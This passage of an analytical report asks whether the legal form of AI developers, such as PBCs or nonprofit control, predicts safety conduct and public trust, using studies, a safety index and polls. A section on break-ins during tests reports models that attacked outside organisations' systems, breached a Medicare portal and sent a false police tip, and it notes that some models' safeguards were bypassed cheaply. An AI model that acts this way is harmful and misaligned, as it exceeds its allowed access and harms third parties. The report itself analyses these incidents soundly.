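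| Hospitals | Risk of death | 2% higher at for-profits | 0.3% to 3.8% higher |
| Dialysis centres | Risk of death | 9% higher at for-profits | 5% to 12% higher |
| Hospitals | Payments for care | 19% higher at for-profits | 7% to 33% higher |

Every estimate favours nonprofits, although two of the intervals include no difference. The estimate for inspectors' findings is about as large as the one for pressure ulcers. Its wider interval means that the studies measured the difference less precisely, not that they found none.

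The effects are modest for any one patient. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, a 2% higher risk would mean 51 of every 1,000 died at for-profit ones. But they can add up across a country. Comondore and colleagues estimated that US nursing home residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all the homes.

Nobody assigned these homes and hospitals to a legal form at random, so the differences could have other causes, such as price. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 German nursing homes. The for-profit homes had lower quality in five of six categories, but they also charged about 10% less, so lower prices may explain some of the difference in quality. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality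 than private providers?* found no significant difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit homes.

Hospitals with different legal forms also tend to do different work. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing, compared with 54% at nonprofit ones. But the for-profit hospitals were less likely to be large or to be major teaching hospitals, and either difference could affect staffing.

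Other results on patients' health are mixed. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%, against 6.53% at nonprofits), but more were readmitted within 30 days. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* followed US patients from 1998 to 2003 and found similar risks of death at both kinds of centre. An earlier national study, of patients in 1990 and 1993, had found a higher risk at for-profits. Treatment changed between the two periods, and the effect of ownership may have changed too.

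Nonprofit care is probably a little better on average, and legal form is probably part of the reason. But a small average difference is a poor guide to any one organisation. Suppose nonprofit homes average 111 hours of staff time for every 100 at for-profit homes, with a standard deviation of 25 hours within each group. If the hours follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen for-profit home will have more staff time than a randomly chosen nonprofit about 38% of the time. A family choosing between two homes would do better to inspect them than to rely on their legal form, and the same is true of anyone deciding which of two AGI developers to trust.

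### Companies that foundations own

At both OpenAI and Carlsberg, a nonprofit controls a business that also has outside investors, which makes Carlsberg a closer comparison than a nursing home. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and lasted longer. Their estimated chance of surviving for more than 40 years was 30%, compared with 10% for the others.

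Part of that gap arises because founders usually donate established companies to foundations, and these have already survived their riskiest years. Suppose 40% of companies reach the age of 20 and a quarter of those reach 40. Then 10% of new companies reach 40, but 25% of companies donated at the age of 20 do, even if the foundation does nothing to help them.

The advantages of foundation ownership are also smaller when the comparison is with family companies. The share of assets financed by owners' money was 11 percentage points higher at foundation-owned companies than at all other companies, but only six points higher than at family companies. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned and family companies did not differ significantly in how often they closed or merged. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stable owner of any kind. Founders with lasting control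 of an AGI developer could provide the same stability even if the company had no public purpose.

Stability may not do the public much good, so other studies look at ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance record. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries and found that the foundation-owned ones scored higher. Thomsen, in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, puts the difference at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries. During the 2008 financial crisis, foundation-owned companies maintained their ESG efforts while many others cut back.

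Copenhagen Business School's *Research* also reports that companies owned by charitable foundations tend to have higher ESG scores than those owned by family foundations. This suggests that the foundation's purpose matters as well as its stability. But a founder who gives a company to charity probably already cared about social and environmental issues, and may have hired managers who did too. ESG scores can also reward a company for its policies and disclosures, which are easier to produce than real benefits.

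The higher scores do not seem to cost much money. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020 and found that those owned by foundations performed at least as well as matched competitors. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany had slightly weaker financial performance than other companies, but about the same wages and policies on hiring and firing. Several foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund Schröder and Thomsen's work. Schröder and Thomsen also concede that a founder's decision to use this form is "clearly non-random".

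Schröder and Thomsen also found that privately held foundation-owned companies invested and earned more than listed ones, which could matter to OpenAI if it ever lists its shares. They suggest that outside stockholders' demands for short-term earnings may be the reason. Thomsen also warns that foundation ownership depends heavily on the foundation's board members, since no profit-driven investors hold them to account.

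Delaware has allowed PBCs only since 2013, so nobody can yet know how many will last 40 years. Researchers also cannot count on seeing PBCs' benefit reports. Comparisons of PBCs with ordinary companies will have the same weakness as the research on foundations, because founders who choose PBC status probably differ in other ways from founders who don't.

### Scoring the AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on a scale from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

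| Company | Legal form | Overall score | Governance | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | 2.66 | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | PBC that a nonprofit controls | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a stock company | 2.01 | C− | D | Yes |
| Meta | Stock company | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a stock company | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
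| xAI | Part of a stock company | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Ordinary for-profit | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The two mission-driven developers came first and second, although Anthropic, in first place, earned only a C+. They averaged 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the other seven. If the order were random, these two companies would take the top two places one time in 36. Dividing the companies in other ways weakens this apparent evidence that legal form predicts conduct.

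The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. The three founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom three, which would happen once in 84 times. By this test, a company's age and whether it answered the survey both predict its score better than its legal form does. Answering the survey also counts towards the score, which explains a little of the link between the two. With only nine companies, almost any trait the leaders share will seem to matter.

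The top-scoring companies share more than a legal form. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and presumably brought some of its early culture with them. DeepMind's founders also worried early on about who would control AGI, and DeepMind scored only 0.27 below OpenAI even though it belongs to an ordinary stock company. DeepMind and Mistral both lack a binding public purpose, yet their scores differ by 1.68. Wealth explains less, since Meta is one of the world's most profitable companies and scored half as high as Anthropic.

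Scores can also change without a change in legal form. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth. By the following summer, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Meta was an ordinary stock company throughout, and xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation long before either edition.

The index's scores partly reflect legal form itself. One of its four governance indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers binding mechanisms that put safety ahead of profit, and PBC status is listed as an example. If the four indicators had equal weight, moving from F to A on this one would add 1.0 to a company's governance score and 0.17 to its overall score. That could account for more than half of OpenAI's lead over DeepMind, but only about an eighth of Anthropic's lead over Meta.

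The top three stay in the same order without the governance domain. Averaging the published letter grades in the other five domains gives Anthropic 2.46, OpenAI 2.12 and DeepMind 2.00. Their order therefore doesn't depend on the credit for legal form, though OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is very small once governance is excluded.

Existential safety is the domain closest to a promise to serve humanity, since it covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and DeepMind got a D. The reviewers found that all three had "no explicit safety strategy", but scored them above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have a binding public purpose, but neither has yet produced a plan that satisfied these experts.

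The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it cannot verify their claims. A secretive company might therefore score worse than an equally careful one that publishes more. The experts also knew which company they were grading, so a good reputation may have raised some grades.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get past the safeguards on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's and Google's each failed for less than $300. The mission-driven developers did better again, but with four companies this result would happen by chance one time in six. According to the Future of Life Institute, both developers' models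 had also faced US government restrictions over security. Those restrictions gave the two companies another reason to strengthen their safeguards.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another measure, which combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Testing more models can make each developer's score more accurate, but it doesn't add developers to the comparison.

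### Break-ins during tests

The index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, just before incidents that showed more about how developers behave when something goes wrong. In the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

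The failures therefore occurred at two PBCs and two ordinary stock companies. The clearest evidence about detection comes from the PBCs, and neither did well. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in late June but let the evaluation continue. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but according to its September assessment, a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's own tests in July.

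Both companies were also slow to tell some of the people affected by related incidents. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reports that the government did not hear about it until September. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. Two incidents are too few to show which company is usually faster, but in both cases a company with a legal duty to consider the public failed to give prompt warning.

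The companies became more open once they began disclosing the incidents. Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and published its findings in August.

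Ranking the four companies by the number of cases they have disclosed would be a mistake. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents. One searches its records carefully and publishes 18, while the other finds and publishes two. The first would seem nine times as dangerous, although its conduct after the incidents was better. A fair comparison would require the same outside investigators to examine every developer's records.

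*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors use similar methods, their findings could support a better comparison of developers than the companies' own reports do.

### Weaker promises to pause

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some earlier versions included a promise to pause development, even if competitors did not. By June 2026, the four highest-scoring companies in the index had all weakened or dropped such promises.

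Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled its earlier commitments and that Meta had also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that these voluntary promises began to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

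In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the frameworks, which mostly allow for a risky release rather than plan one. But a promise with such an exception gives the public little protection during a race, when they would need it most.

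Only two of the four companies have a binding public purpose, yet all four retreated, so legal form cannot explain the retreat. Competition is a better explanation, because at least two of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors do.

A weaker promise does not prove that a developer cares more about profit than about the public. Suppose that a pause would spare the public $30 billion of harm if no competitor released a similar system in the meantime, and nothing if one did. Suppose also that a pause would let a less careful competitor take the lead if it went ahead, which would itself do the public $10 billion of harm. If *p* is the chance that a competitor goes ahead, the pause helps the public only if

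30 × (1 − *p*) > 10 × *p*

which means that *p* must be below 75%. A developer that cared only about humanity would refuse to pause alone if it thought its competitors were more likely than that to continue. The trouble is that every developer can reason in the same way. If each expects the others to go ahead, they all will, and the public will suffer harm that a joint pause would have prevented. The argument also gives developers a reason to exaggerate how reckless their competitors are.

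Other changes to the frameworks were improvements. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and several US states. Regulation seems to have led companies of every legal form to put more in writing, and competition seems to have weakened the promise that was hardest for them to keep.

The mission-driven developers stand out on whistleblowing. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full policy on how staff can report safety concerns. But the reviewers thought OpenAI's treatment of staff had not always matched its policy, so publishing a policy may be a better sign of openness than of good conduct.

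Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies also reversed earlier bans on military work. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a duty to consider the public, but they then made opposite choices about the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". OpenAI made the same choice as Google.

Anthropic's remaining limits are narrower than some might expect. The reviewers criticised its military work, citing a reported link between Claude and a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

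In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. All the proposals depend on companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. None of the companies has offered to stop first, although the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have more legal freedom than Alphabet's to make that offer at their stockholders' expense.

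## Surveys of whom people trust to build advanced AI

Few people read company charters or safety indexes, but pollsters have asked the public for years whom they trust to build AI. The answers might show whether people trust developers more if they are nonprofits or promise to serve humanity.

### Where nonprofits ranked in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov ran for an Oxford research centre in June 2018. Each respondent rated how much confidence they had in five organisations, from a list of 15, "to develop AI in the best interests of the public".

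| Organisation | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 12% |
| Tech companies | 44% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 11% |
| An international research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 41% | 19% |
| Amazon | 40% | 12% |
| A nonprofit AI research organisation (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | 23% |
| Google | 39% | 13% |
| National Security Agency | 38% | 13% |
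| Apple | 37% | 14% |
| FBI | 35% | 12% |
| CIA | 35% | 13% |
| NATO | 30% | 21% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 14% |
| Facebook | 19% | 13% |

The nonprofit came seventh, but more people had no opinion of it than of any other organisation on the list. Among those with an opinion, 52% had confidence in the nonprofit and 51% in tech companies. That would put the nonprofit third, behind universities (59%) and the military (56%). Only 600 to 730 people rated each organisation, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

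OpenAI had no commercial subsidiary in 2018, so it was a fair example of a nonprofit. Respondents who moved their mouse over its entry could read that it was a nonprofit, had "backing from tech investors" and "seeks to develop safe AI". The note mentioned the legal form and the mission alongside investor backing, which could have aroused suspicion, and many people may never have opened it. The survey therefore can't isolate the effect of the word "nonprofit", though it gives no sign that being a nonprofit was a large advantage.

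A company's name made much more difference. People had more than twice as much confidence in "tech companies" as in Facebook. On a separate question about managing AI in the public's interest, 42% had confidence in tech companies and 27% in the federal government.

### Companies and governments in 2026

Later polls use different wording, so their numbers do not continue the 2018 series. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Asked about US companies' ability "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 25% had some, and 59% had little or none. The share with little or none was also 59% in August 2024. OpenAI proposed and completed its restructuring between the two polls, apparently without changing the public's view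 of AI companies in general.

People had even less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The share with little or none rose from 62% to 67%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how much Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with at least some trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers businesses in general, so respondents may have had a bank or a supermarket in mind rather than an AI developer.

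Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans and published the results in June 2026. Only 15% believed AI companies could manage what they were building, and 71% wanted regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of companies like itself.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, comes closer to measuring whether people believe developers' stated motives. In the poll, 9% of respondents thought AI companies propose regulations for their own industry mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they do so mainly to benefit themselves. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and a third were not sure.

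In the same poll, 49% wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% wanted the companies to. Pew's respondents had little confidence in either, but people can distrust the government and still prefer it to the companies.

People outside the US often feel differently. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) puts average net trust in AI (the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it) at about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. It found distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of the AI giants.

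### Trust in named developers

Anthropic placed 15th and OpenAI 68th in a reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies in America, which Axios (2026) published in May. For the ranking, The Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 18,523 Americans between February 13 and March 3. Each respondent rated two companies they already knew, and about 325 people rated each company.

Anthropic did much worse in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three-quarters did not trust its CEO, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

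These results conflict less than they seem to. The Harris Poll counted only opinions from people who knew the company, and in June only 51% of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. People can also admire a company without trusting its chief executive. Timing may have mattered too. The Harris survey was under way when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, and the results on Amodei appeared in late August, after Anthropic had begun to disclose that its models had broken into outside systems.

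Neither result tracks the companies' legal forms. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a binding public purpose, but they ranked 53 places apart. The three chief executives run companies with very different structures, yet young people distrusted them to a similar degree. In Morning Consult's figures, Google's Gemini was the only AI brand that consistently gained trust and xAI lost the most, though both belong to ordinary stock companies.

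Politics seems to affect OpenAI's reputation more than the company's restructuring does. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The restructuring probably didn't cause this change, because Axios found that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that more Democrats than Republicans doubt that the government can regulate AI, a reversal since the presidency changed hands.

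### Do people know which developers are nonprofits?

None of these pollsters appears to have asked whether respondents knew that Anthropic is a PBC or that a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board. Most people probably do not. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked respondents whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, and most did not know enough to tell them apart. Anyone who has never heard of Anthropic cannot know its legal form, so Verasight's figures suggest that at most about half of Americans could have known it in June, and the true share is probably far lower.

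In Britain, YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO* describes ChatGPT as better regarded than the average AI brand among people who know it, despite a well-publicised court battle over OpenAI's structure. They may have forgiven OpenAI, or they may never have connected the dispute with ChatGPT.

A poll on AI developers' legal form would have to account for respondents who guess. Researchers at Caltech asked registered voters which of ten technology companies they had heard of, and added a fictional company to the list. A poll on legal form could similarly include a fictional nonprofit to measure how many people claim to recognise it.

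Pollsters could run an experiment to test whether a developer's legal form or a promise to benefit humanity affects trust. They would describe the same imaginary developer to everyone, but call it a nonprofit for a randomly chosen half of respondents and an ordinary company for the rest. Within each half, a random subset of respondents would also read the promise. Any large difference in trust would then come from the form or the promise, because random assignment would spread respondents' other opinions evenly across the versions.

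Verasight used this method for a related question about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% when the question attributed the idea to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders. With about 850 people in each group, the five-point gap could be due to chance. Both results suggest that most Americans want a share of the surplus, whatever they think of the companies' missions. But the question did not mention any costs, or who would vote the shares.

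### What experts recommended

Experts are more likely to know how the developers differ. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 specialists from AGI developers, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023. They rated 50 practices, and on average 85% agreed with each one. About 87% thought developers should explain publicly how they make high-stakes decisions, and almost as many wanted outsiders to audit developers' governance.

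The listed practices did not cover nonprofits or PBCs. Respondents could suggest missing practices, and one proposed that developers protect themselves against lawsuits for giving up profit for public benefit. Other suggestions included a governance structure that lets developers make this tradeoff, and an independent board with a mandate to put society's benefit above profit. Several respondents raised the balance between profit and public benefit, but nobody rated these suggestions, so the survey doesn't show how many experts agreed with them. PBC status already provides much of the legal protection, but it doesn't require a board to put society's benefit above profit.

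Two respondents suggested a clause like the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival.

Experts' support for a practice also poorly predicts whether developers will follow it. In 2023, 92% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but by June 2026 the leading companies had weakened their promises to do so. One possible early sign was that respondents who worked at AGI developers rated pausing 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that vague wording may have made the practices easier to support.

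### Nonprofit leaders on the OpenAI Foundation

Some nonprofit leaders are very sceptical of the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) draws on interviews from around January 2026. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, asked whether the Foundation was a real one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected to the overlap between its board and the company's. She contrasted it with the conversions of California's nonprofit health insurers, which created foundations that the companies did not govern.

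The other main complaint was that the Foundation gave away too little money. It had recently announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, about 0.03% of its $130 billion in assets. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the amount "embarrassingly small". Most large US foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would be $6.5 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such minimum. In its defence, most of its wealth was OpenAI stock rather than cash, and it had pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

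During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics to look for links to him. Robert Ross, who had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, found this "distressing". He also described an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company.

PICO California, a community organising network, had a better experience. It received $450,000 with no unusual restrictions after a fairly simple application. It stayed in the critics' coalition and wanted the Foundation to give more.

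These opinions come from a few people, several of whom were campaigning against the arrangement, so they cannot show what most nonprofit leaders think. Their organisations might also benefit from larger grants. Their concern about the boards is still more informative than general distrust of AI companies, because it is about a specific arrangement that others can check.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

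Surveys can measure whether people expect a developer to keep its promises, but not whether it deserves that trust by being willing to keep them even when doing so is expensive and nobody is watching. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a question put to Americans in November, is about trustworthiness, but the answers record only respondents' opinions of it.

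Suppose 40% of the public trust a developer, and that share falls to 20% after a newspaper reveals that the developer has skipped safety tests for years. The developer deserved no more trust before the story than after it, because it was already skipping the tests and the public didn't know.

A bigger sample does not solve this problem. With nearly 52,000 respondents, Anthropic could estimate Americans' opinions to within about half a percentage point. But if most respondents had read the same few headlines, their answers contained little information about AI companies beyond what was in those headlines.

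Opinions about conduct are better evidence when they come from people who have seen it. A nurse who reports unsafe staffing has worked on the ward, whereas a ChatGPT user can judge the answers but not what OpenAI would do if safety became very expensive. Safety researchers inside the developers would know more, so a confidential poll of them could be more informative than a much larger poll of the public, though even they might be lenient toward an employer whose stock they own.

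Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier research showing that trust in institutions can strongly affect how new technologies are regulated. A developer with an undeserved good reputation might therefore face weaker rules than it should, and a careful one with a bad reputation might lose business to a reckless competitor. Independent checks would reduce both risks, and the public seems to want them. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported requiring AI companies to submit their most powerful systems to outside evaluators before release.
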